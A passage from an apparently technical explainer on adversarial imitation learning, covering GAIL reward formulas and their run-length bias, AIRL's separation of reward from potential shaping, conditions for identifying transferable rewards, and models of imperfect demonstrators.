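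TRPO wastes much of this practice because it discards its data after each update. Kostrikov and colleagues instead store every step in a replay buffer and train the policy with an off-policy algorithm, which can learn from data collected by earlier policies. Their discriminator therefore compares the demonstrator with a mixture of past policies. In principle, they should reweight the old data to represent the current policy, but they found that the method works well without this correction. Their method reduced the practice needed by a factor of about ten on average.

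In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) found that starting from a cloned policy barely helps, though Ho and Ermon had expected it to. The cloned policy deteriorates soon after adversarial training starts because its first updates depend on a discriminator that is still random.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, confirm this diagnosis with a bound that separates the error of the initial policy from the error of the initial reward. Cloning reduces only the policy error, so their method also uses the clone's log probabilities as the initial reward. If the demonstrator follows the maximum causal entropy model, the log probability of its action is Q(s, a) − V(s), which equals the true reward plus the expected value of the next state minus the value of the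 current one. Over a whole run, the value terms cancel except for the starting state's, so differences in total reward between policies are the same as under the true reward. The method has a better guarantee than adversarial training from scratch and outperformed existing adversarial methods in the paper's experiments.

### Rewards that lengthen or shorten the run

The formula that turns D into a reward can matter more than the demonstrations. There are three common choices:

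| Reward | D = 0.25 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.75 | Effect on run length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 0.29 | 0.69 | 1.39 | favours long runs |
| log D | −1.39 | −0.69 | −0.29 | favours short runs |
| log D − log(1 − D) | −1.10 | 0 | 1.10 | depends on the discriminator |

All three rewards increase with D, so each is higher for actions that look more like the demonstrator's. They differ in sign, which matters when the learner can affect how long a run lasts. GAIL implicitly gives zero reward after a run ends, so a learner that ends a run early misses out on further reward if every step's reward is positive, but avoids further penalties if every step's reward is negative.

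Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example in which the demonstrator goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to a goal, where the run ends. Suppose a learner goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. The best discriminator gives D = 0.5 for the step from 1 to 2, D = 2/3 for the step to the goal, and D = 0 for the step back, which the demonstrator never takes. With the reward −log(1 − D) and γ = 0.99, the direct route earns 1.78 and the detour 2.44. The step back earns nothing, but it lets the learner collect the reward for the step from 1 to 2 twice.

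They also trained a Hopper policy with an untrained discriminator that output 0.5 for every input, so the learner earned 0.69 for each step it stayed upright. Without any demonstrations, it reached about a third of the demonstrator's score and did better than cloning. A good score is therefore weak evidence of imitation on tasks where falling ends the run, which include Hopper, Walker, Ant and Humanoid in Ho and Ermon's experiments. The reward for staying upright does not explain their result on HalfCheetah, where runs have a fixed length and GAIL still matched the demonstrator.

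The bias does the most harm when speed matters. Kostrikov and colleagues had people use a virtual reality controller to show a simulated robot arm how to reach a block quickly. With 600 demonstrations and the always-positive reward, the learner failed completely.

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) uses a reward that can take either sign, but this does not fully solve the problem. Early in training, the discriminator easily tells the untrained learner from the demonstrator, so most rewards are negative and the learner often ends the run as soon as it can. Kostrikov and colleagues propose continuing every finished run, for both the demonstrator and the learner, in an artificial "ended" state and letting the discriminator assign a reward to it. If the demonstrator finishes early, the ended state is typical of the demonstrator and gets a higher reward. With this change, their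 method learned the arm task quickly. Orsini and colleagues later found that −log(1 − D) did much better than the other rewards on tasks with variable run lengths, but this advantage disappeared once they added the ended state.

### Half a million agents

Orsini and colleagues implemented more than 50 design choices in one configurable program and used it to train over 500,000 agents on ten tasks. They also examined how to keep the discriminator from becoming too good. If it recognises all of the learner's behaviour with certainty, D is near 0 everywhere, and the reward, −log(1 − D), is near 0 for good and bad attempts alike. The reward then doesn't indicate which attempts were closer to the demonstrator's behaviour.

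Researchers usually prevent this with regularisation designed for adversarial training, such as spectral normalisation, which limits how sharply the discriminator's output can change with its input. This worked best overall, but dropout and weight decay, two standard techniques from supervised learning, were only slightly worse. The learner did very well without explicit regularisation on the four easiest locomotion tasks, but regularisation mattered on Humanoid and on tasks where a simulated hand opens a door or hammers a nail. Without a regulariser that acts on the network itself, the discriminator worked best with a learning rate at least a hundred times lower than the policy's. Rescaling the inputs often had a larger effect than the choice of reward or reinforcement learning algorithm, and it helped on some tasks and hurt on others.

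Most experiments on adversarial imitation, including Ho and Ermon's, use artificial demonstrations, generated by trained policies. Orsini and colleagues compared these with human demonstrations on the door and hammer tasks and found that the best settings differed. Smaller discriminators and more regularisation worked better with human data, as did hiding the actions from the discriminator, although showing them had helped on most tasks with artificial demonstrations. The best reward changed from the either-sign reward for artificial data to −log(1 − D) for human data.

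They suggest that a learner often cannot match human behaviour exactly. People pause to think, and in these recordings they also chose when to stop, while the learner's runs always lasted 200 steps. With an ideal discriminator, −log(1 − D) corresponds to the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which stays finite however large the mismatch. The either-sign reward corresponds to KL(learner‖demonstrator), which is infinite if the learner enters a state that the demonstrator never visits. Human data were available for only two tasks, so this is a plausible explanation rather than a general rule. It is still a good reason not to use benchmarks with artificial demonstrations to choose a method for human ones.

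Orsini and colleagues also used the true reward to score every configuration. People who use imitation because no reward exists cannot tune a method this way, so they will find the study's best results hard to reproduce on a new task.

### The case for trying something simpler

Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank (2021), in *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*, gave each method the same tuning budget and came to a less flattering conclusion. These are some of their scores on four simulated bodies:

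| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 571 | 787 | 1,078 | 1,107 |
| Cloning | 629 | 509 | 1,006 | 220 |
| GAIL | 421 | −863 | 13 | 281 |
| AIRL | 270 | 24 | 445 | 322 |
| Moment matching | 591 | 226 | 1,193 | 645 |

Moment matching rewards the learner for pairs that resemble the demonstrator's under a fixed measure of similarity, so it has no discriminator to train. It did best overall, though it used more than 10 gigabytes of memory, over ten times as much as any other method. Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank recommend trying non-adversarial methods first.

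Their set-up put GAIL at a disadvantage in several ways. They kept every twentieth step from a million recorded steps of demonstration, which left about 50,000 pairs, compared with Ho and Ermon's 200, and cloning benefits from plentiful data. They gave GAIL the either-sign reward without an ended state, which may be why it scored only 13 on Hopper, where falling over immediately would end the negative rewards. Their reinforcement learning algorithm was also weak, since it scored well below the demonstrations on Walker even when it trained on the true reward.

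Even so, their advice is sound for anyone with plenty of demonstrations and a limited tuning budget. GAIL can do very well, but it has many settings that can ruin it. Its training is also less steady. The 2026 paper *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control* measured how far scores jumped around their trend and found larger jumps with GAIL than with its own method on three of four tasks.

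### A balanced discriminator and poor play

In theory, training has succeeded when the discriminator can do no better than chance. Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea (2026) report a case in *KlaskTron-IL* where the discriminator was close to chance and the learner still played badly. Their benchmark uses Klask, a tabletop game in which two players move magnetic pegs from under the board to knock a ball into each other's goal. A robot that costs less than $2,500 can play the game, and a simulator is accurate enough for some policies to transfer to the robot without further training.

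GAIL's discriminator ended with 55–60% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. However, the learner mostly stayed near the centre of the board. In games against itself, it scored 0.116 goals per round, slightly more than a clone's 0.102, and it lost its own peg in the goal more often.

To find out what the discriminator had learned, Sohm and colleagues took recorded situations and changed only the distance between peg and ball. Moving the peg closer always made the discriminator attribute the situation more to the demonstrator. But its output D ranged only from 0.50 to 0.52, so moving towards the ball hardly changed the reward. They suggest using such tests to discover which features a hand-written reward should include, even if the discriminator itself is a poor reward.

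The comparison had a flaw, so it does not show that GAIL itself is at fault. The demonstrator's speed was limited to 0.2 metres per second, while GAIL's learner could go up to 1.0 and did so in 99.65% of steps. A competent discriminator could have separated the two by speed alone. Its accuracy of 55–60% therefore suggests that it was undertrained, perhaps because Sohm and colleagues paused its training whenever it became too accurate. They also evaluated only one GAIL policy and never ran it on the robot.

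On this benchmark, training the clone on 5 million steps instead of 80,000 improved its predictions on held-out data but not its results in play. On the real robot, the clone made contact with the ball 31% less often than its demonstrator.

The opposite failure occurs when the discriminator works but the policy does not improve. In *TAD*, Zhu and Wang (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter robot policy in simulation to pick up an object and put it on a plate. The policy took camera images and a written instruction as input. A stronger policy served as the demonstrator, supplying 12,800 samples of the arm's eight joint positions, which the discriminator compared with the learner's.

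In an early version, the discriminator's accuracy approached 99.8% while the policy's success rate stayed at about 25%. Neither weakening the discriminator nor changing its inputs and reward helped. Success rose to 68.8% only in a run with a much higher learning rate for the policy, though the runs also differed in other ways. With more updates per batch, success reached 76.6%, up from 26.2% before adversarial training. A method that could ask the demonstrator to score every action reached 81.6% with a fifth as many practice runs.

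Joint positions contain no information about the object, so the discriminator could not detect whether the task was complete. In one run, the robot put the object on the plate and then took it off again. The success rate was 58.6% when success required the object to still be in place at the end. The experiment covers one task, and Zhu and Wang did not compare the method with behavioral cloning on the same demonstrations. But the experiment shows that adversarial imitation can improve a large modern policy without a task reward, and researchers have applied related methods to language models.

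### Robots that move like people

Roboticists often use the discriminator to judge style while an ordinary reward defines the task. A robot rewarded only for walking speed may learn an ugly gait. Adversarial motion priors (AMP), which Peng and colleagues introduced in 2021, add a reward for movement that a discriminator cannot distinguish from recorded human motion. The discriminator compares changes in posture from one moment to the next. It has to work without actions because recordings of people contain no motor commands.

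The style reward can be a small part of the total. *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) weights the task reward at 0.9 and the style reward at 0.1, and uses 127 clips of human walking as the reference. In *Humanoid Dodgeball* (2026), the style reward lies between 0 and 1, so it also favours longer episodes, but this does little harm when the robot is supposed to stay upright.

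A single discriminator can work poorly when a policy must learn several kinds of movement. According to *T-GMP* (2026), distinct styles may merge into one during training, so the paper also gives the discriminator terrain information. *Humanoid Dodgeball* uses four discriminators, one for each direction in which the robot can dodge. *Unified Walking, Running, and Recovery for Humanoids via State-Dependent Adversarial Motion Priors* (2026) uses one discriminator for getting up after a fall and another, which also receives the target speed, for walking and running.

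Human movements may also be impossible for a robot with different limbs and motors. *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch* (Takebayashi, Perantoni et al., 2026) uses the robot's experience to estimate which demonstrated movements it could perform, and adds more of them as the robot improves. *ADP* (Lee, Lee et al., 2026) replaces human posture with physical quantities such as momentum and contact forces, taken from computed reference motions. The robot withstood pushes 16.7% stronger than it did with AMP and recovered in about half the time.

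Other researchers are dropping the discriminator. In *FMP*, Cheng, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2026) object that it has to train alongside each new policy, with access to the full set of recordings, and that it cannot indicate which movement suits the situation. For example, a well-formed tennis swing still looks human when it comes at the wrong time.

The method first trains a generative model on short clips of human motion and then freezes it. During the robot's training, it adds noise to the robot's last fifth of a second of movement, and the model reconstructs the movement given the task, such as where and when to hit the ball. The reconstructed movement is similar but more human, and the robot earns a reward for staying close to it. A real humanoid trained this way returned tennis balls with forehand and backhand strokes. In the tennis experiments, neither the task reward alone nor a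 version of the model without information about the ball produced both strokes.

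## Recovering a reward that survives a change of environment: AIRL

Once GAIL has trained successfully, its discriminator outputs 0.5 for every state and action, so it provides no lasting reward. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) also trains a learner against a discriminator, but it builds the discriminator around a reward function that stays informative when the output settles at 0.5. It also restricts this function so that the reward may work in other environments.

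### A reward inside the discriminator

The idea came out of guided cost learning, the maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) method that reweights trajectories from a policy only roughly suited to the current reward. As Gleave and Toyer explain, each sampled trajectory τ gets the weight

w(τ) = exp(r(τ)) / q(τ),

where r(τ) is the trajectory's total reward and q(τ) is the probability that the policy produces it. Dividing by the sum of the weights cancels the unknown constant Z(θ). Take the two routes with rewards of 2 and 1, and a policy that picks each of them half the time. The weights are 14.8 and 5.4, or 73% and 27% of their sum, which are the probabilities in the maximum entropy model.

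Long trajectories make these weights unreliable. If the weights of two trajectories differ by a factor of 1.1 per step, they differ by a factor of nearly 14,000 after 100 steps, so a single trajectory can dominate the estimate.

In 2016 Finn, Christiano, Abbeel and Levine recast the method as a generative adversarial network. The best possible classifier of trajectories outputs p(τ) / (p(τ) + π(τ)), where p is the demonstrator's probability of producing the trajectory and π is the learner's. We can calculate π(τ) from the learner's own action probabilities, because the probabilities of the environment's responses appear in both p and π and cancel. Only p is unknown, so the discriminator has to learn only that part:

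D(τ) = exp(f(τ)) / (exp(f(τ)) + π(τ)).

When the learner matches the demonstrator, D is 0.5 everywhere, as in GAIL. In AIRL, however, exp(f) then equals the demonstrator's probability, which is exp(total reward)/Z in the maximum entropy model. So f is the total reward minus a constant.

Fu and colleagues found no earlier implementation of this proposal, so they wrote one. Given as many samples as AIRL and GAIL, it failed on all but the simplest of their four benchmark tasks. They found that a discriminator trained on whole trajectories easily overfits and gives the policy a poor signal to learn from.

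### From whole runs to single steps

AIRL applies the same structure to one step at a time:

D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a | s)).

The learner's reward is log D − log(1 − D). Both logarithms contain the term log(exp(f) + π), which cancels, leaving

log D − log(1 − D) = f(s, a) − log π(a | s).

Over a whole run, the −log π terms add up to the entropy bonus of the maximum causal entropy model, so the learner is solving a standard reinforcement learning problem with reward f plus this bonus.

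Suppose the demonstrator and the learner visit a state equally often, but the demonstrator takes some action there 60% of the time and the learner takes it 20% of the time. The best discriminator outputs 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75, which corresponds to f = log 0.6 ≈ −0.51. The learner's reward is −0.51 − log 0.2 ≈ 1.10, so it takes the action more often. Once it reaches 60%, its reward for the action is 0 and D is 0.5. But f is still −0.51 for this action and −2.30 for one that the demonstrator takes 10% of the time, so f keeps the information that GAIL loses at the end of training.

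At that point exp(f) equals the demonstrator's probability of taking the action. In the maximum causal entropy model this probability is exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)), so

f(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

This difference, called the *advantage*, measures how good an action is compared with the value of the state, assuming the demonstrator's policy is followed afterwards. Fu and colleagues consider this version of the algorithm efficient for imitation but a poor way to learn a reward, because the advantage depends on what each action did in the training environment.

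### Swapping two actions

Suppose every run starts in state S, where the action "left" leads to G and "right" leads to W. The agent then stays there forever, earning a reward of 1 per step in G and 0 in W. The reward in S is 0. With γ = 0.9, being in G is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so going left from S is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and going right is worth 0. The advantages are 0 for left and −9 for right, ignoring the entropy bonus, which changes them by only about 0.0001. The agent has no choice in G or W, so the advantage there is 0.

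If we swap the destinations so that left leads to W and right leads to G, an agent trained on the old advantages still loses nothing by going left and loses 9 by going right.

| Reward used for training | Choice before the swap | True return | Choice after the swap | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage | left | 9 | left | 0 |
| Reward on states alone | left | 9 | right | 9 |

The cause is *potential shaping*, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′, where Φ is any function of the state. In the discounted sum over a run, the agent gains γᵗ⁺¹Φ(sₜ₊₁) at step t and loses the same amount at the next step, so only −Φ(s₀) remains. No policy can influence that term, so the best policy stays the same. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that, apart from rescaling, no other change to a reward preserves the best policy whatever the dynamics are. Demonstrations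 from one environment therefore cannot distinguish a reward from its shaped versions unless we restrict the rewards the learner may consider.

With deterministic dynamics, the advantage is the true reward shaped by the value function, r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s). In the example, V is 9 in S, 10 in G and 0 in W. Going left gives 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0, and going right gives 0 + 0 − 9 = −9. If we recompute the formula with the new next states after the swap, left gets −9 and right gets 0, which is correct. The agent goes wrong only because f(s, a) stores one score per action, and those scores were computed from the old next states.

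### Separating the reward from the shaping

AIRL therefore splits f into two learned functions:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The function g is meant to learn the reward, and h to account for the shaping. If training works perfectly, h becomes the demonstrator's value function. Training follows GAIL's loop, except that the discriminator's updates adjust g and h, and the learner's reward is f − log π. The discriminator takes π(a | s) from the current policy. Afterwards, we keep g and use it as the reward to train a new policy in the new environment.

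This last step can fail even if the imitation went well. The discriminator only has to distinguish the current policy from the demonstrations, so it can stop penalizing the mistakes of earlier policies, and a policy trained from scratch may repeat them. Fu and colleagues reduced this problem by training the discriminator on samples from the previous 20 rounds as well as the current one.

Two theorems justify restricting the learned reward to states. The first assumes that the true reward depends only on the state. If a learned reward also depends only on the state and produces the demonstrator's policy in a suitable training environment, it equals the true reward plus a constant, so it gives the right policy under any dynamics.

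To see why, let r be the true reward, and let k(s) be the difference between the values of state s under r and under g. Since both rewards produce the same policy,

g(s) − r(s) + k(s) = γk(s′)

for every state s′ that can follow s, if the dynamics are deterministic. The left side does not depend on the action, so k must have the same value in all the states that can follow s. If enough states share a predecessor, this forces k to be the same everywhere, and g and r can differ only by a constant.

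Fu and colleagues define "enough" exactly with the *decomposability condition*. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either in one step. The condition holds if chains of these links connect every pair of states.

The example with S, G and W fails the condition. G and W are linked because S leads to both, but nothing leads to S. In G the advantage is 0, so AIRL would learn g and h such that g(G) + 0.9h(G) − h(G) = 0, which means g(G) = 0.1h(G). Likewise, g(W) = 0.1h(W). The advantages of the two actions in S differ by 9, so h(G) − h(W) = 10 and g(G) − g(W) = 1, which is the true difference. But g(S) and h(S) can rise by the same amount without changing f, so the learned reward for S is arbitrary.

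This does no harm after the swap, because every run leaves S immediately, but it matters if the new environment lets the agent stay in S. If g(W) is 0 and training happens to end with g(S) = 5, staying in S forever earns 50, while going to G earns 5 + 9 = 14.

Gleave and Toyer give a less obvious case. On a checkerboard grid where every move goes to an adjacent square, each move takes the agent to a square of the other colour, so no link connects the two colours. With γ = 0.9, we could add 9 to the reward of every white square and subtract 10 from every black one. An agent starting on white then gets 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0 extra over every two steps, so its behaviour doesn't change and we can't detect the error from the demonstrations. In a new environment with a "stay" action, the agent could stand still on a white square and collect the extra 9 at every step. If the training environment has a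 "stay" action, the condition holds and this error becomes detectable.

The second theorem states the converse, that a reward which gives the right policy under all dynamics must depend on the state alone. This holds for rewards that depend only on the state and action. If two actions lead to the same next state, a true reward on states makes them equally good, so a learned reward that favors one changes the policy. But the theorem's wording also covers rewards that depend on the next state, and it is too strong for those. Gleave and Toyer prove that a shaped reward gives the same maximum entropy policy under all dynamics when the shaping term uses the actual next state.

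The remaining undetermined constant in the reward is harmless only if the policy cannot affect the length of a run. Otherwise, the constant can favour longer or shorter runs, as GAIL's rewards can. AIRL cannot learn to compensate because its discriminator is never given the state after a run has ended.

### The original experiments

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL on small random problems with 16 states, 4 actions and randomly drawn transition probabilities. The true reward was 1 for acting in one particular state and 0 elsewhere. When g depended only on the state, AIRL recovered this reward up to a constant. When g could also depend on the action, AIRL learned a shaped advantage instead. Under newly drawn transition probabilities, the state-only reward led to optimal performance, while the action-dependent reward led to performance only slightly better than that of random actions.

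The next experiment used a maze in which a point moves to a goal. A wall forced the point to go round on the left in training and on the right in testing. Only AIRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently. Rewards that depended on actions favoured the old path, which the wall now blocked.

In the last transfer test, a simulated four-legged "ant" learned to run forwards. Fu and colleagues then shrank and disabled its two front legs.

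| Method | Mean score on the disabled ant |
|---|---|
| Training on the true reward | 315.5 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | 130.3 |
| Whole-trajectory discriminator, state-only reward | −43.4 |
| Policy learned by GAIL, without retraining | −58.8 |

The original ant ran sideways. The disabled ant, trained on AIRL's reward, turned to face forwards and crawled with its hind legs. No demonstration showed this gait, so the reward must have captured something about the goal. Still, the ant scored only about 41% as much as a disabled ant trained on the true reward.

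The comparison with GAIL confounds the method with retraining, because AIRL's learner practised with the disabled legs and GAIL's policy did not. The comparison with AIRL's state-action reward is more informative. The learner given that reward also retrained in the new environment but did not move forwards at all, so the restriction to states made the difference. The tests also suited the method, since reaching a place and running forwards are goals that a function of the state can express, and the learned g was a simple linear function.

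When the environment stayed the same, AIRL and GAIL performed almost equally well. Each method learned from 50 demonstrations by a trained policy, and AIRL's reward could depend on the action.

| Method | Pendulum | Ant | Swimmer | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | −179.6 | 1,537.9 | 141.1 | 1,811.2 |
| GAIL | −226.0 | 1,358.7 | 140.2 | 1,642.8 |
| AIRL | −204.7 | 1,238.6 | 139.1 | 1,839.8 |
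| Whole-trajectory discriminator | −261.5 | 460.6 | −10.6 | −670.7 |

Fu and colleagues take this as evidence against the common belief that IRL is a less efficient way to learn a policy than direct imitation. However, restricting the reward to states lowers performance even when the environment stays the same. It reduced AIRL's score on Ant to 1,089.3 and its score on HalfCheetah by more than half.

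### When the guarantee applies

Gleave and Toyer rederive AIRL's results and find that the results depend on strong assumptions. The proof that g equals the true reward assumes a perfectly trained discriminator and policy, but training isn't guaranteed to produce them. Gleave and Toyer show that AIRL's updates follow the maximum entropy likelihood when f is already the advantage for some reward, but f may never be an advantage during training. Their proof also leaves out discounting, which people routinely use with AIRL. They regard this proof as an intuition for why the method often works.

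Random outcomes can also make it impossible for f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s) to equal the advantage, whatever g and h are. Suppose one action reaches a good state 90% of the time and a bad one otherwise, while another action has the opposite odds. The actions have different advantages, but f depends only on the states before and after the action, so it gives both the same score whenever they lead to the same state. Fu and colleagues treat f as a noisy estimate of the advantage in this case, which is reasonable, but their proof does not cover it.

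The decomposability condition is also hard to check. Fu and colleagues write that all the environments in their experiments satisfy it. Gleave and Toyer could not determine whether it holds for Atari games or the usual simulated robot benchmarks.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, replace the condition with an exact one. They start from a maximum entropy demonstrator whose policy we know perfectly. For any function v we like, exactly one reward produces that policy and makes v its value function:

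r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)].

Knowing the policy exactly therefore still leaves one number per state undetermined. In a problem with 16 states and 4 actions, a reward consists of 64 numbers. The policy supplies only 48 independent numbers, because the four probabilities in each state add up to 1. The other 16 are the values v(s), and more demonstrations in the same environment will not reveal them.

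Making the reward depend only on the state can remove this freedom. The right side of the formula must then be the same for every action, which gives many more equations than unknowns. For most policies these equations have no solution, so the restriction is an assumption about the demonstrator. For example, a driver who dislikes sudden steering has a reward that depends on the action, and a reward that depends only on the state, such as the kart's screen image, may not explain how they drive.

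Cao and colleagues prove that if a state-only reward exists, we can identify it up to a constant as long as every non-constant function of the state has some state where its expected next value depends on the action. The checkerboard fails this condition because of the function that is 1 on white squares and 0 on black ones. Every move from a white square leads to a black one and vice versa, so the function's next value is the same for every action.

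The original decomposability condition has a gap. In an environment with a single action that can lead from any state to any other, demonstrations reveal nothing about the reward because the demonstrator has no choices. Yet this environment appears to satisfy decomposability, since every pair of states is linked. Cao and colleagues show that links between states are enough if outcomes are deterministic, or if each state has as many truly different actions as possible next states. In other random environments, we have to check the exact condition.

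### A disputed rank condition

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose a different test. Let P be the matrix of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the demonstrator's policy, and let |S| be the number of states. They argue that AIRL can recover a transferable reward if

rank(P − I) = |S| − 1,

where I is the identity matrix. A follow-up by the same first author, Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, calls this condition necessary and sufficient when γ is close to 1. It also argues that the condition almost always holds in large environments. If every row of P is drawn at random, then as the number of states grows, one singular value of P − I is 0 and all the others are close to 1.

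The checkerboard is a counterexample. A demonstrator who sometimes makes each possible move can get from any square to any other, which gives P − I the required rank. But the demonstrations are also compatible with adding 9 to the reward on white squares and subtracting 10 from the reward on black ones.

The derivation averages over the demonstrator's actions, which discards the comparison between actions that identifies the reward. This leaves a system of equations relating the error in the learned reward, b(s), to a function k(s). The rank condition ensures that a given b determines k up to a constant, but transfer requires b itself to be constant, which the condition does not ensure.

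The condition can also be too strict. Zhang and colleagues describe a three-state example where the agent can move from the middle state to any of the three but can never leave the other two. The rank is 1 instead of 2, and they conclude that AIRL cannot recover the reward. But if a separate action leads to each state, the result of Cao and colleagues implies that the reward is identifiable, because the demonstrator's choices in the middle state reveal how much each destination is worth.

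Another weakness of the random-matrix argument is that it lets every state lead to every other in one step, while a kart can only reach nearby positions. Zhang and colleagues extend the argument to a limited number of obstacles, and in their simulations the singular values move further from 1 as the barriers get wider.

The experiments by Zhang and colleagues are useful whether or not their theory is right. Several earlier studies had reported that AIRL's rewards transferred poorly, often after replacing its reinforcement learning algorithm with soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses old data. Zhang and colleagues instead learned the reward with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which uses only data from the current policy, and then trained the new policy on that reward with SAC. They tested this on three changes of maze, the disabled ant, and an ant with legs twice as long. In every case,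 the new policy's performance was close to that of a policy trained on the true reward. Rewards learned with SAC gave poor results.

The earlier paper attributes this to SAC's entropy bonus, which ties the learned reward to the policy, while the follow-up attributes it to the extra variance from reusing data. The earlier paper's argument assumes a demonstrator who maximises reward without an entropy bonus, whereas AIRL's derivation assumes one who has the bonus. If a reward learned with AIRL fails to transfer, either explanation is a reason to try a different reinforcement learning algorithm before concluding that the demonstrations are inadequate.

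### Demonstrations from several environments

A more direct solution is to watch the demonstrator in more than one environment. In the first version of the example with S, G and W, a reward of 9 for going left, with G and W equally good, fits the demonstrator's behaviour as well as a preference for G does. If the same demonstrator goes right after the swap, the reward for going left no longer fits. We can then solve the equations for both environments, without assuming that the reward depends only on the state, and find that the two actions have equal rewards and that G is worth 10 more than W.

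Cao and colleagues prove this in general. Demonstrations from two environments with the same reward identify that reward up to a constant, even if it depends on actions, provided the environments' dynamics or discount factors differ in a suitable way. For the kart, this could mean recording the same driver with two different steering ratios.

This result still requires perfect knowledge of both policies. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows how misleading that assumption can be, using an example with two states in which the demonstrator wants to be in state 1. In one environment the actions have no effect, so the demonstrator chooses at random. In the other, a single action changes the transition probabilities by a small amount β. For any β above zero, the pair of environments satisfies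 the requirement for exact identification.

Suppose a learner infers the *opposite* reward, under which state 1 is bad. The demonstrator's behaviour is still optimal in the first environment, where their actions make no difference, and almost optimal in the second, where they make very little. With a finite number of recordings, the learner could easily accept this reward. In a third environment, where actions control the next state, the reversed reward makes the agent avoid the state that the demonstrator wanted.

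So it matters how different the environments are. For each environment, the changes to the reward that the demonstrator's behaviour cannot reveal form a subspace, like a plane through the origin. If we observe two environments, only the changes in both subspaces remain entirely hidden. But if the subspaces are nearly parallel, a small error in fitting each environment can still leave a large error in the reward, just as it is hard to locate the point where two lines cross at a shallow angle.

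Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure this with the second principal angle θ between the subspaces. The first is always zero, because neither environment can reveal a constant added to every reward. If the demonstrators are within ε̂ of optimal under the learned reward, a policy trained on that reward in *any* new environment falls short by at most a constant times

ε̂ / sin²(θ/2).

For small angles, halving the angle quadruples the bound. The constant is often very large. With an ordinary entropy bonus of weight 1, rewards of size up to 1 and γ = 0.9, it contains the factor e²⁰, about 485 million. So the formula is useful for comparing environments but not for deciding how many demonstrations to collect. The authors note that the bound describes the worst case and that a tighter one may be possible.

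The constant also grows as the demonstrator becomes more consistent, since the method infers how much an alternative matters from how often the demonstrator takes it. In the example with S, G and W, the maximum entropy demonstrator goes right about once in 8,100 runs. A set of 1,000 demonstrations has an 88% chance of containing no such run. A set without one would show that G is better than W, but not whether the difference is 10 or 20.

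A single environment can still be enough if the change is small. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that a reward learned in one environment works approximately in others with similar dynamics, even when the reward depends on actions. The bound on the error grows with the *largest* principal angle between the old and new dynamics. A slight change to the kart's steering is a much easier case than reversing the joystick.

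They tested the theory on a grid where wind sometimes pushes the agent an extra square. One demonstrator faced a north wind and the other an east wind, and the learner had between 1,000 and a million demonstrations of each. They then used the learned reward under a south wind, and in still air with the meanings of the actions rotated. Both transfers improved as the training wind became stronger, which made the two training environments more different. Demonstrations in nearly still air left the reward poorly determined.

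Collecting demonstrations under many different dynamics is expensive, so it helps to choose the dynamics well. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) proposes a two-phase method for choosing them. The learner first cycles through all the available dynamics to get a reliable estimate of the reward, then requests demonstrations under whichever dynamics would most reduce its remaining uncertainty. The paper proves a guarantee for transfer to any dynamics, with a rate that does not depend on the number of available dynamics. In its experiments, the method needed significantly fewer demonstrations to learn a transferable reward.

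## Demonstrators who err, know more than the learner or disagree

The guarantees for adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) assume one demonstrator with one goal, who sees the same state as the learner and makes only mistakes that the maximum causal entropy model allows. People often meet none of these conditions, because they make systematic mistakes, notice things that no sensor records, and do the same task in different ways.

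Behavioural cloning, DAgger and generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) mostly copy the demonstrator's systematic mistakes. Inferring a reward function can reduce this problem, because the learner can interpret an action as a failed attempt to reach a goal. But this requires a correct assumption about how the demonstrator's behaviour relates to their goals.

### Three models of a demonstrator

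Researchers call this assumption a behavioural model. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) describes the three most common ones. Two of them use Q*(s, a), the expected discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards.

- An *optimal* demonstrator takes only actions with the highest Q*.
- A *Boltzmann-rational* demonstrator takes each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ*(s, a)), so costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. A larger β means fewer mistakes.
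- A *maximum causal entropy* demonstrator maximises expected reward plus α times the entropy of their choices.

The Boltzmann and causal entropy models make the same predictions for a single choice, but they can differ when one choice leads to another. Suppose a driver can take exit A, which ends the run with a reward of 1, or road B, which leads to three exits worth 0.5 each. With β = 1, the Boltzmann model predicts that the driver takes B 38% of the time. With α = 1, the causal entropy model predicts 65%, because the entropy bonus for the later choice raises the value of B from 0.5 to 1.60. A demonstrator who fits the causal entropy model can therefore choose the worse action more often than the better one.

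### Which errors a model tolerates

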